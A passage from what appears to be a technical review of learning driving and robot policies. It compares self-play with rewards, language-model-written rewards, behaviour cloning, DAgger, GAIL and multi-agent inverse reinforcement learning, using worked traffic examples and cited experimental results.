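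The two setups differ in too many ways for the gap in the scores to count as a failed replication. Unlike the Tartu policies, GIGAFLOW trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. The Tartu networks have about 0.6 million parameters against GIGAFLOW's 6 million, although size made little difference in the team's early experiments. They also trained for far less simulated time, 630 years for the Deep Sets network and 57 for the Transformer. Sisask and colleagues don't know why GIGAFLOW ran so few red lights with what seems to be a similar penalty. GIGAFLOW's main text also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but its appendix lists one only for red lights.

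The Tartu study also gives some support to self-play. On Waymax, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenarios, worse than GIGAFLOW but less than half the rate of the behaviour-cloning policy. When the penalty for leaving the road was above 0.25, cars rarely left it, and the exact weight made little difference.

### Do rare situations come out better?

If simulated practice mainly helps with rare situations, its advantage should be largest in the hardest tests. Rowe and colleagues trained a policy by self-play and then taught a camera-based policy to copy it, without human trajectories. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the camera-based policy averaged 38.5, while a planner of the same design that had learned from human driving averaged 35.7. But on the scenarios that HUGSIM rates as extreme, the camera-based policy scored 21.6 and the planner scored 32.5. The cause may be vision rather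 than driving skill, since the self-play policy had learned to drive in a world of plain boxes. Even so, this result does not support the argument that simulated practice helps with rare situations.

Wu and colleagues, who work mainly at Applied Intuition, report the opposite pattern. They say that their policy, trained without demonstrations, scores highest on both a standard nuPlan benchmark and InterPlan, which tests unusual scenes such as construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. They fill their simulator's maps with such hazards because they doubt that random variation alone provides enough of them. But this requires someone to think of the hazards, much as writing a reward requires someone to think of its terms.

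Some of the benefit may come from training in simulation with a reward, regardless of how the other cars are controlled. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among simulated traffic and found no consistent advantage for self-play, even though the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a policy to an unfamiliar city with only the city's map, and *SHRED* (2026) extends self-play to pedestrians and cyclists, giving each type of road user its own reward and way of moving.

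### Rewards from language models

If people struggle to write a reward term for yielding or politeness, a language model might be able to write it. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, prompted GPT-4 to write reward functions as code and trained simulated robots on them. It then fed the results back to GPT-4 so that the model could revise its code. This automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues saw in driving research. The reward is still readable code, so people can run the same sanity checks on it.

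A model can also score behaviour directly. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, used GPT-4V, a model that handles images as well as text, to help a small wheeled robot move around people. The robot's planner picks the action with the lowest cost,

$$C = \alpha\, C_{\text{goal}} + \beta\, C_{\text{obst}} + \gamma\, C_{\text{social}}$$

where the first two terms cover progress and obstacles. For the third, GPT-4V looks at the camera image and recommends a direction and a change of speed, and the social cost grows with the difference between that advice and the action under consideration. An answer takes about three seconds, so the robot asks only when it detects a person, a gesture or a door. In four indoor scenarios, the average success rate improved by at least 27% over a planner without the social term and a policy cloned from human-operated robots.

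The prompt included an instruction to move to the right when passing someone, which the researchers suggest changing for countries where people keep left. They report that GPT-4V navigated well without such guidance but made better decisions with it. Writing an instruction like this is much easier than writing a formula, but the writer still has to know the local convention.

Newer models that score a robot's progress on a task can miss mistakes along the way. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on recordings of a real robot arm picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel and opening a drawer. All three tracked progress well in clean, successful attempts. But they got between 0.09 and 0.33 out of 1 on a measure of whether the progress score drops when something goes wrong, such as a poor grasp. A robot trained only to raise such a score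 would be penalized little for these mistakes.

Qin and colleagues trained their own scorer on recordings in which people had marked when the operator began to correct a mistake. It reached 0.74 on the same measure. They then used the scores to give good segments of the demonstrations more weight in behaviour cloning. Over 80 trials, the average success rate was 41% with ordinary cloning, 63% with weights from one of the earlier scorers and 80% with weights from the new one. All of these policies learned by copying people, so the improvement does not show that a robot could learn the tasks from the score alone.

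## The case for copying the demonstrated behaviour

Sisask and colleagues could not write a reward term for yielding, but any long recording of Tartu traffic would show drivers yielding. A program that copies those drivers does not need the term. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) add in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an imitator usually needs less data than reinforcement learning and trains more stably, because it does not have to discover good behaviour by trial and error.

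The main argument for copying is that a program behaving exactly as the experts do will score as well as they do under any utility function, so if the experts behave well, nobody has to find out which utility function is right.

### Why an exact copy needs no utility function

Write $\pi_E$ for the experts' policies and $\hat\pi$ for the learned ones. Since an agent's value is a sum of its rewards weighted by the occupancy measure, subtracting one value from the other gives

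$$V_i^{\pi_E} - V_i^{\hat\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) - \rho_{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\,r_i(s,a)$$

If the two occupancy measures are equal, every bracket is zero, so the difference is zero for any $r_i$. This holds for all the agents at once, even if their interests conflict. Two programs that reproduce the 70% and 30% of mornings at the narrow gap earn A and B exactly what the drivers earned, whatever the payoffs in the table.

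*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that inferring a reward of unrestricted form and then training a policy on it would, in theory, reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly. A designer who wants only the behaviour could therefore match the occupancy measure directly, without inferring a reward.

Real copies are only approximate. If no reward is larger in size than $r_{\max}$, then

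$$\left|V_i^{\pi_E} - V_i^{\hat\pi}\right| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\left|\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) - \rho_{\hat\pi}(s,a)\right|$$

Suppose the copies follow the drivers' custom except on 2% of mornings, when A is nearer but both cars go. Two frequencies are off by 0.02 each and no payoff is larger than 10 in size, so neither driver can lose more than 0.4 a morning on average. A loses 0.02 × 13 = 0.26. If both cars had waited on those mornings instead, A would have lost only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. Both sets of copies match the drivers' frequencies equally well, but only the first crashes. Someone who doesn't know the payoffs can't tell which mistake is worse, so an approximate copy brings back some of the problem that an exact copy avoids.

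The argument also assumes that everyone follows the learned policies. A driver who notices that a car trained to copy demonstrated driving always gives way may start pushing in. Bergerault and colleagues study this problem.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning adjusts a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, usually by minimising the logarithmic loss:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

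Behavioural cloning trains a policy to minimise the sum of the negative log-probabilities it gives to the expert's actions. An action given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Cloning needs no reward, no simulator and no further contact with the expert.

When the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, designers often minimise the squared difference from the expert's action. This can fail badly when experts disagree. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, steering straight at it gives the smallest squared error. One remedy is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise and can represent both routes.

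### How small errors compound

A cloned policy learns from the states that the expert visited, but in use it visits states that result from its own actions. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps.

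With an error rate of 0.01 and a drive of 100 steps, the quadratic bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because a 100-step drive can't contain more than 100 mistakes. If a car that errs once keeps erring until the end, the chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and summing this over 100 steps gives about 37 expected mistakes.

The bound on extra cost is much lower for a policy that errs at a rate of 0.01 in the states it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is linear in $T$ when $u$ is fixed. With $u = 1$, the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the expert needs several steps to recover and $u = 5$, it is 5. But if a single wrong action ruins the rest of the task, $u$ is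 as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

### Two ways to learn from the program's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to bring the error rate down in the states that the learner actually reaches:

1. Record the expert and clone a first policy.
2. Run that policy and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
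4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and clone again.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can share control so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations that never arise under later policies. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game, where the expert was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

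DAgger requires an expert it can query. A program can easily answer thousands of queries, but a person has to judge what they would have done in a situation someone else created. In traffic, a designer would have to ask several drivers about the same moment.

The method of Ho and Ermon, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, uses practice instead of further questions. It trains a policy and a classifier $D$ against each other:

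$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_{\pi}(s,a)\,\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\Big)$$

The classifier learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy earns a reward for pairs that the classifier takes for the expert's. For a given policy, the best possible classifier outputs

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) + \rho_{\pi}(s,a)}$$

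Suppose an expert driver spends 1% of the time close to the kerb and the policy spends 4%. The classifier's output near the kerb is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, compared with 0.99/1.95 ≈ 0.51 on the rest of the road. The policy therefore gets a higher reward by moving away from the kerb, and it can learn to do so by practice even if no recording shows how.

Ho and Ermon used a classifier because exactly matching the recorded behaviour is a poor goal when data is limited. Most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and a policy that matched the recordings exactly would never visit them. A classifier can rate unrecorded behaviour as similar to the expert's.

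| Method | What it needs besides recordings | What happens in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing | The policy has to guess |
| DAgger | An expert who answers questions during training | The expert supplies the right action |
| GAIL | A simulator or real environment to practise in | The policy learns to return to expert-like behaviour |

### When cloning is better than its reputation

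For years, the quadratic bound was a standard reason to distrust plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that the horizon, meaning the number of steps in the task, can matter much less than the bound suggests. Let $H$ be the horizon, $n$ the number of recordings and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration. If each step is worth up to one point, the usual analysis of cloning bounds the loss, up to constants, by

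$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

With the logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert and one policy that applies at every step, they proved a bound of

$$\frac{H\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

For a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and 100 steps, the first expression is about 138 points, which is more than the maximum of 100, and the second is about 1.4. If the total reward is capped rather than growing with the length of the task, the second bound does not depend on the horizon.

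The new result from Foster and colleagues is consistent with the bound from Ross and colleagues, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues analyse whole trajectories. A longer recording contains more examples of what the expert does, so cloning with the logarithmic loss can make fewer errors per step. If the error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the quadratic bound for 100 steps falls from 100 mistakes to 1.

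Foster and colleagues tested their theory by cloning expert programs for a simulated two-legged walker and for the Atari game BeamRider, using tasks of different lengths. The results fit the theory. With the same number of recordings, longer tasks were no harder to imitate, and in BeamRider the copies did slightly better on them. The researchers also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, questioning the expert during training cannot improve on this kind of cloning. They still expect that DAgger, which does question the expert, has real advantages in practice that current theory is too coarse to explain.

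The conditions are hard to meet for human behaviour. The candidate policies must include the expert's own, which nobody can check for a human driver. People also vary their actions in the same situation, and when an expert randomises, the quadratic penalty can be unavoidable unless the expert can recover easily from mistakes.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, because a program that can copy a choice between Go and Wait exactly will never match a steering angle to the last decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some tasks the resulting errors grow exponentially with the horizon. If an error grew by 10% per step, for example, a millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Their result applies even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the physical system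 is stable, so that disturbances die out on their own.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's recordings, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in. Each system has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would destabilise the other. The learner could stay safe by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. If it copies the corrections closely, it will destabilise one of the two systems.

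Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several methods on a system built to be difficult. Ordinary cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. All of them eventually did worse than taking random actions or no action, which produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up. The walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions but did not drift in this way, so errors do not always grow exponentially, though designers have to guard against the possibility.

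One safeguard is more varied data. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that simple cloning works if the expert can steady the system and the recordings cover a wide enough range of states. Robotics teams already collect such varied recordings. In *ForceLDM* (2026), a study of tasks such as plugging in a USB stick, operators deliberately misaligned the plug and then corrected it. About 20–30% of the demonstrations included such recoveries. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that recordings alone are not always enough for unstable systems, whatever the algorithm.

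### Copying several agents at once

The simplest extension to several agents is joint cloning. If the agents choose their actions independently once they have seen the state, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and the loss splits into one part per agent:

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\sum_{i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

A designer can therefore clone each agent separately. This works only if the recorded state includes whatever the agents use to coordinate. Suppose the narrow gap has a traffic light that the recordings omit. Each clone learns to go half the time, as its driver does, but the clones choose independently because they don't observe the light. They crash on a quarter of mornings and both wait on another quarter. Each clone averages −1.25, against 2.5 for each driver.

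Song and colleagues extended GAIL to Markov games by giving each agent its own classifier. Each policy has to imitate its expert while the other policies are also changing. They built three versions: a centralised one for agents that share a reward, a decentralised one that assumes nothing about how the rewards are related, and a zero-sum one for two opposing sides.

They tested these on four small simulated games, using 100 to 400 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. The experts were programs with access to the true rewards. The learners had no such access, but the researchers used the rewards to score them afterwards. In the two cooperative games, the centralised and decentralised versions consistently beat cloning. In one of these games, a speaker that knows the goal but cannot move has to guide a listener that doesn't know it. The centralised version reached expert level in that game with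 200 demonstrations, while cloning fell well short even with 400.

In the competitive games, each method controlled one side and a cloned opponent controlled the other. In Predator-Prey, three slow pursuers chase a faster agent. In Keep-Away, an agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary tries to stop it. The table shows the agent's reward, so higher is better when a method controls the agent and lower is better when it controls the adversaries.

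| Method | Predator-Prey, as agent | Predator-Prey, as adversaries | Keep-Away, as agent | Keep-Away, as adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −93.20 | −93.20 | 24.22 | 24.22 |
| Separate GAIL for each agent | −90.55 | −93.71 | 26.22 | 24.04 |
| Centralised | −91.36 | −93.75 | 26.61 | 23.28 |
| Decentralised | −85.00 | −95.22 | 28.73 | 23.56 |
| Zero-sum | −89.4 | −95.48 | 27.80 | 23.19 |

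The decentralised version did best as the agent in both games and the zero-sum version did best as the adversary, but the adversaries' advantage over cloning was only 2–4%. The opponents were clones that did not adapt, so these scores are weak evidence of how the policies would do against someone who studied their weaknesses.

Song and colleagues also had simulated walkers carry a long plank together. The ten demonstrations came from flat ground with heavy weights, but the learners had to cross bumpy ground with lighter weights. Walkers trained by cloning failed 39.8% of the time, and those trained by centralised GAIL failed 26.2% of the time. The GAIL walkers practised on the bumpy ground, whereas the cloned ones learned only from the recordings, so the comparison reflects the value of practice as much as that of a better way to copy.

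Their algorithm also differs from their theory. In the theory, each learned policy must match its expert while the other agents are still the real experts. Recorded experts cannot respond to the learner, so the algorithm trains the learned policies alongside each other. The theory also assumes that the inferred rewards lead to a single equilibrium, but the narrow-gap example has three.

### People demonstrating to a swarm

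Song and colleagues' experts already had good policies. This is convenient for an experiment, but if a program already produces the desired behaviour, there is no need to imitate it. Kraus and Kuckling (2026) point out in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* that most work on swarms has this problem.

In one study, people demonstrated tasks to a simulated swarm of three wheeled robots by giving commands such as "stop" or "come here" to some or all of them. Each of the six missions had five runs, and each run used one human demonstration, replayed to give five 51-second recordings. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) then trained a single policy, and every robot ran its own copy using only its own sensors. GAIL's classifier assessed the swarm as a whole using 23 measurements, such as average speed and how far apart the robots were.

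| Mission | Policies trained on the human demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Standing still | As good as the demonstrations |
| Full speed | Better than the demonstrations |
| Controlled speed | Apparently worse than before training |
| Gathering together | Improved, but short of the demonstrations |
| Spreading out | Slightly improved |
| Foraging | Faster movement, but still random |

Kraus and Kuckling conclude that the method worked on every mission except controlled speed and foraging, which seems generous given the small improvement in spreading out. The full-speed result is also an odd success for imitation, because the learned policies scored higher by failing to copy the demonstrated robots' habit of stopping to turn whenever they met a wall.

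The gathering mission shows a weakness of matching frequencies. The demonstrated robots came together quickly and then stood still for most of the recording. The learned policies also mostly stood still, which reproduced most of the demonstration but not its purpose, which was to gather. In foraging, where robots had to carry virtual items between two coloured areas, the classifier distinguished the learners from the demonstrations so easily that small improvements made no difference to its output, so the policy had nothing to guide it towards better behaviour.

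Foraging also provides some of the best evidence for demonstrations. The human-controlled robots usually scored more than 150 points, while none of the policies trained directly on a written reward for the same mission reached 100. People could therefore demonstrate better foraging than reinforcement learning produced, although the robots could not learn it from the demonstrations.

Kraus and Kuckling ran the policies for the other five missions on real robots. The behaviours remained recognisable, except that under one policy meant to spread the robots out, they gathered instead. A safety system that turned robots away from collisions lowered some scores and raised others. Three robots in an empty arena are very different from a crowd, but the demonstrators were human, which is unusual in this field.

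### Robots trained on demonstrations

Copying has had its largest practical success with robot arms. Developers record people operating a robot remotely (teleoperation) and train policies on the recordings. Some recent policies start from large general models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

More demonstrations generally help. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports success rates for policies that each learned one kitchen task: 13.5% and 19.5% for two tasks with 49 demonstrations, 50% for one with 196, and 68.5% for one with 490. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the number of demonstrations.

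*FOMI* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it keeps the tasks fixed. It adapted π0.5, a general robot model, to tasks that involve pushing against objects. People demonstrated the tasks with a hand-held device and no robot. The average success rate was 42.0% with 25 demonstrations per task, 59.1% with 50 and 78.4% with 100. With 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task it was 70.5%, possibly because those came from the robot that later did the tasks. Teleoperation produced 8.4 demonstrations per ten minutes, compared with 17.8 for the hand-held device. Half an hour therefore yields about 25 teleoperated demonstrations or 53 hand-held ones, and at those amounts teleoperation was still the better use of time.

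Others rely on large amounts of data. In 2026, Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of movements that people had recorded with hand-held devices, and then adapted it to robots. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi robotics 1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, it averaged 75% success with less than ten hours of data for each new task, while a model from the company Physical Intelligence reached 40% in the same test. The robotics company Generalist, which has an interest in the claim because it sells an alternative, told The Robot Report that earlier general models with success rates above 90% had depended on enormous teleoperation datasets, which are expensive and hard to expand.

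A robot that succeeds three times out of four is of little use in a factory, even if that rate is impressive in a laboratory. Cloned policies fail partly because they copy the demonstrators' mistakes. Qin and colleagues cloned policies from recordings of mixed quality. The policies picked up a spoon in 60% of attempts but opened a drawer in only 10%, even though there were 200 recordings of the drawer task and 80 of the spoon task.

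Many developers therefore add reinforcement learning after imitation. According to Physical Intelligence, an expert's corrections are useful only if they address mistakes the robot actually makes. Its operators run the current policy and take over when it goes wrong, much as in DAgger. The robot also practises alone and learns from whether each attempt succeeded. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) tests the combination of corrections and practice on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The number of tasks completed per hour more than doubled on some of the harder tasks, and failures fell by roughly half.

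Speed is another reason to go beyond copying, because a robot that faithfully copies a slow operator will also be slow. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* says the company's robots learn from their own successes and failures, "free of the demonstrator's limits". The company says it has "line of sight" to complete reliability, which is a manufacturer's forecast rather than a result.

These developers have returned to rewards, but for tasks where success is easy to recognise. A person can see whether a robot has assembled a box, but it is much harder to judge whether a robot has walked through a crowd politely. A robot arm alone at a table also does not have to deal with people who react to it. The results are strong evidence that copying gives a good starting policy, but weaker evidence that practice can make that policy good enough for social settings.

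### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

The proof that an exact copy of the expert's behaviour achieves the same value relies on an unstated assumption that each reward depends only on the recorded state and action. If the outcome also depends on something the expert could see but the recording omits, a policy can match every recorded frequency and still do much worse than the expert.

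Suppose a driver regularly passes a parked van. On 5% of trips a child is about to step out from behind it, and the driver, who sits high enough to see over the van, brakes every time. The car's sensors sit lower and record only the van. A clone learns to brake on 5% of trips, which matches the rate in the recordings, but it picks those trips at random, so it brakes for only one child in twenty. More recordings would not help, and neither would DAgger, because the driver's answers would still depend on a child that the sensors do not record.

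In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) studies hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the action and the outcome. They can lead a program to infer causes that do not exist. For example, airlines sell more tickets during the holidays and charge more for them. If the data leave out the season, a program may conclude that raising prices increases sales.

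Shao's imitation method uses the history of a task as well as its current state, because earlier events may contain evidence of what the expert knew. For example, if the history includes a child walking behind a van, a cloned driving policy has a reason to brake even though the child is now hidden. The history can also mislead, because it includes the effects of unrecorded disturbances, so the method tries to separate those effects from the evidence of what the expert knew.

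Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which cloning can reach the expert's performance despite missing information. A designer draws a diagram of which variables affect which others and checks it for certain patterns. Roughly, cloning is safe if, given what the learner can see, nothing else that influenced the expert's action also affects the outcome. For example, it is safe to clone a driver's braking at a red light if the car's camera can see the light. But the check relies on the diagram being correct, and a designer who doesn't know that the driver can see over the van will leave that out.

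Missing information is probably one reason Kraus and Kuckling's robots learned so little about foraging from people. The operator could see the whole arena, including both coloured areas, while each robot could sense only other robots within two metres, its own bumper and the colour of the floor under it. Demonstrations by several human experts nearly always leave out some information. Each driver at a junction knows where he is going and how rushed he is, and may have made eye contact with another driver, but a recording of the traffic usually shows only how the cars moved.

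## The case for inferring utilities from behaviour

A driving policy cloned from an expert has no demonstration to copy on a road the expert never took. If the designer knew what the expert wanted from a journey, a planning program could compute how to achieve it on the new road. On this view, the utility function is the part of a demonstration that is compact and carries over to new situations. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, observe that an agent's goals can often be stated briefly, even when learning the resulting strategy directly would take an enormous amount of data. Their examples include robots on unfamiliar terrain and route recommendations for drivers heading to new destinations.

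Suppose two drivers always let the car nearer a narrow gap go first. They never get into a standoff, so a policy trained to imitate them has no data on how to end one. Someone who knew their payoffs would know that neither driver gains anything from a standoff and that either could improve the outcome by going, but not which of them should go.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) lists further uses for inferred rewards, such as finding faults in an imitation algorithm and working out what agents intend. An agent trained on inferred rewards may also outperform the expert, which an exact copy cannot do. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a way to outperform the expert consistently by combining inverse reinforcement learning with partial knowledge of the reward's form.

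### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning usually finds a reward function by repeated guessing:

1. The designer chooses a family of possible reward functions, such as weighted sums of delay, braking and distance to other cars.
2. The program guesses the weights.
3. It works out which policy would maximise the guessed reward.
4. It compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's.
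5. It changes the weights so that the expert's behaviour scores better relative to the policy's.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the two behave alike.

Suppose a driver adds two minutes to his trip to avoid a street with ten speed bumps. If he cares only about time and bumps, each bump bothers him at least as much as 12 seconds of delay. On another day he drives over ten bumps rather than accept a five-minute detour, so each bump bothers him no more than 30 seconds of delay would. The designer can predict that he would take a one-minute detour around ten bumps in a town he has never visited. The designer can't predict whether he would take a three-minute detour, because 18 seconds a bump falls between the two bounds.

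Step 3 is slow, because the program has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for every new guess.

### Many utilities fit the same behaviour

The speed bumps gave a range because the driver faced two different choices. Recordings often contain much less. Suppose that at the narrow gap A always goes and B always waits, and that the designer assumes this is a Nash equilibrium. The designer can then conclude only that A does at least as well by going as by waiting when B waits, and that B does at least as well by waiting as by going when A goes.

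Those two inequalities are the only restrictions on the eight numbers in the payoff table. A crash could lower B's payoff by 1 point or 1,000. A's payoff from a crash could be anything, even a large positive number, because A cannot cause one while B waits. Utilities of zero everywhere also fit, since a driver who doesn't care what happens has no reason to change what he does. Ng and Russell had already pointed out this last problem for single agents.

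The differences matter as soon as a program has to act under uncertainty. Keep the other payoffs as they are and let a crash cost $c$. A driver should then go if the probability that the other car goes is below

$$q^* = \frac{3}{5 + c}$$

Utilities with costs of 1, 10 and 1,000 all fit the recording perfectly, but their thresholds differ. With the true cost of 10, the threshold is one in five. With a cost of 1, it is one in two, so a car using that utility would pull out at nearly even odds of a collision. With a cost of 1,000, it is 0.3%, and the car would hardly ever move if it had any doubt.

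### Treating choices as noisy

The most common remedy is to assume that experts usually choose well but sometimes don't. In the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the probability of a whole trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos (2023), in *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

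$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z_\theta}$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $R_\theta(\tau)$ is its total reward under parameters $\theta$, and $Z_\theta$ adds up the exponentials for all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to one. A trajectory worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. (If chance affects what happens next, the formula also has to include the probabilities of those events.) The name comes from information theory, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Of all the distributions that match the expert's average reward, this one is the most spread out, so it adds the fewest assumptions of its own.

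The program looks for the parameters that make the $K$ recorded trajectories most probable, by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_\theta(\tau_k) - K \log Z_\theta$$

The first term favours reward functions that give the recorded trajectories high reward. The second stops the program from raising the reward of every trajectory. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program adjusts each weight according to the difference between the amount of that feature in the recordings and the amount the model predicts. For example, if drivers brake hard twice a trip and the model predicts five times, the program lowers the weight on hard braking until the model also predicts two.

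The model rules out the all-zero utility in most cases, because that utility would make every trajectory equally likely. Each of the four outcomes at the gap would then occur on a quarter of mornings.

It also uses the frequency of mistakes to estimate how much the expert minds them. Suppose B knows that A is going. The model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{B waits})}{P(\text{B goes})} = \exp\left(\frac{u_{\text{wait}} - u_{\text{go}}}{T}\right)$$

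where $T$, the temperature, is a measure of how randomly B chooses. If B waits 99% of the time, the ratio is 99, so the difference in payoff is $T \ln 99$. That is about 4.6 at temperature 1 but 9.2 at temperature 2. The true difference in the payoff table is 2 − (−10) = 12, which would need a temperature of about 2.6. B's behaviour alone cannot separate a driver who minds crashing a little and chooses carefully from one who minds it a lot and chooses carelessly.

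For a single driver this may not matter, because doubling all his payoffs changes neither his best action nor the ratios between his payoffs. At temperature 2, B would wait on 99.75% of the mornings when he knows A is going, and would go on about 82% of the mornings when he knows A is waiting. The log odds of these choices are 6 and 1.5, so whatever temperature the designer assumes, the designer will infer that B loses four times as much payoff by driving into A as by prolonging a standoff.

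The scale does matter to a designer who wants to add up several drivers' utilities. If driver A chooses twice as erratically as driver B but the designer assumes that both have the same temperature, A's inferred payoffs will be half as large as they should be relative to B's. A traffic system that maximised the total would then favour B.

In practice, the estimate also depends on mistakes that good experts rarely make. With a payoff difference of 12 and a temperature of 1, B would pull out in front of A about once in 163,000 mornings. A recording of 100 mornings would almost certainly contain no such mistake, and the best-fitting payoff difference would then be infinite. Designers therefore have to limit the rewards. Wälchli and colleagues keep each reward between −0.5 and 0.5, which they found made learning faster, and Yu and colleagues penalise large parameters to reduce overfitting. These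 limits don't come from the recordings, but they affect how bad a crash can appear.

Wälchli and colleagues tested their version on three simulated bodies, using 100 trajectories per body recorded from a program trained on the true reward. The learned policies reached 95% of the best true score for a swimmer and a one-legged hopper, but only 65% for a two-legged walker. The walker's policy still earned 500 points under the inferred reward, the maximum possible, so anyone checking only the inferred reward would have missed the shortfall.

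They then applied the method to a school of 25 simulated fish and report that the inferred reward reproduced the school's movement. The recordings came from an established mathematical model of schooling, and the method assumed that every fish had the same reward function. That assumption is reasonable for a school, but it would rule out most of the conflicts that occur in traffic.

### What "rational" means among several agents

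To infer a utility from behaviour, a designer must assume something about how the two are connected. For a single agent, the designer can assume that the agent maximises its utility, perhaps with some noise. In a game, each player's best action depends on what the other players do, so the designer has to assume something about how the players respond to each other. Waugh and colleagues call inferring utilities in this setting the inverse equilibrium problem.

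They replace optimality with regret, meaning how much a player could gain by changing his behaviour according to some fixed rule. Suppose a traffic light at the gap favours each driver half the time and both obey it. One possible rule for B is to go even when the light favours the other driver. Under the true payoffs, he would lose 12 points on half of all mornings, or 6 per morning on average. If B enjoyed crashing and got +10 from it, he would instead gain 8 points on those mornings, or 4 per morning on average.

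The designer doesn't know which kind of driver B is. Waugh and colleagues therefore don't try to choose one utility before making a prediction. They require the predicted behaviour $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the recorded behaviour $\sigma$ under every utility that is a weighted sum of the known features:

$$R(\hat\sigma, w) \le R(\sigma, w) \quad \text{for all weights } w$$

Whatever the true weights are, the players then have no more reason to depart from the prediction than from what they did. The all-zero utility does no harm here because every behaviour has zero regret under it, so the condition holds automatically, and other weights still restrict the prediction. Many predictions usually satisfy all the conditions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy.

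The inferred utilities can also be used to predict behaviour in a new game with the same features, which is the main reason to care about utilities. This prediction assumes that players with low regret in the old game would also have low regret in the new one. Since that assumption can fail, the method allows some violations and penalises them. The method applies to games with a single payoff table and no state that changes over time.

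Yu and colleagues wanted a method for Markov games with large state spaces that also allowed for mistakes. A Nash equilibrium does not allow for them, because its players never choose an action they know to be worse. One existing alternative was the logistic quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent chooses better actions more often, and which actions are better depends on the other agents also choosing noisily.

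Yu and colleagues proposed another, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In this model, drivers A and B take turns revising their choices. At each turn, one driver makes a noisy choice in response to what the other is currently doing, as in the formula for B above. If they continue for long enough, the share of time they spend in each outcome settles, and these shares give the joint policy. There is only one such policy for any set of payoffs.

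At the narrow gap with temperature 1, A would go first on about 49% of mornings and B on about 49%. Both would wait on 2.4%, and they would crash on about three mornings in a million. Because each driver responds to what the other is doing, they would coordinate much better than in the Nash equilibrium where they randomise separately and crash on 4% of mornings.

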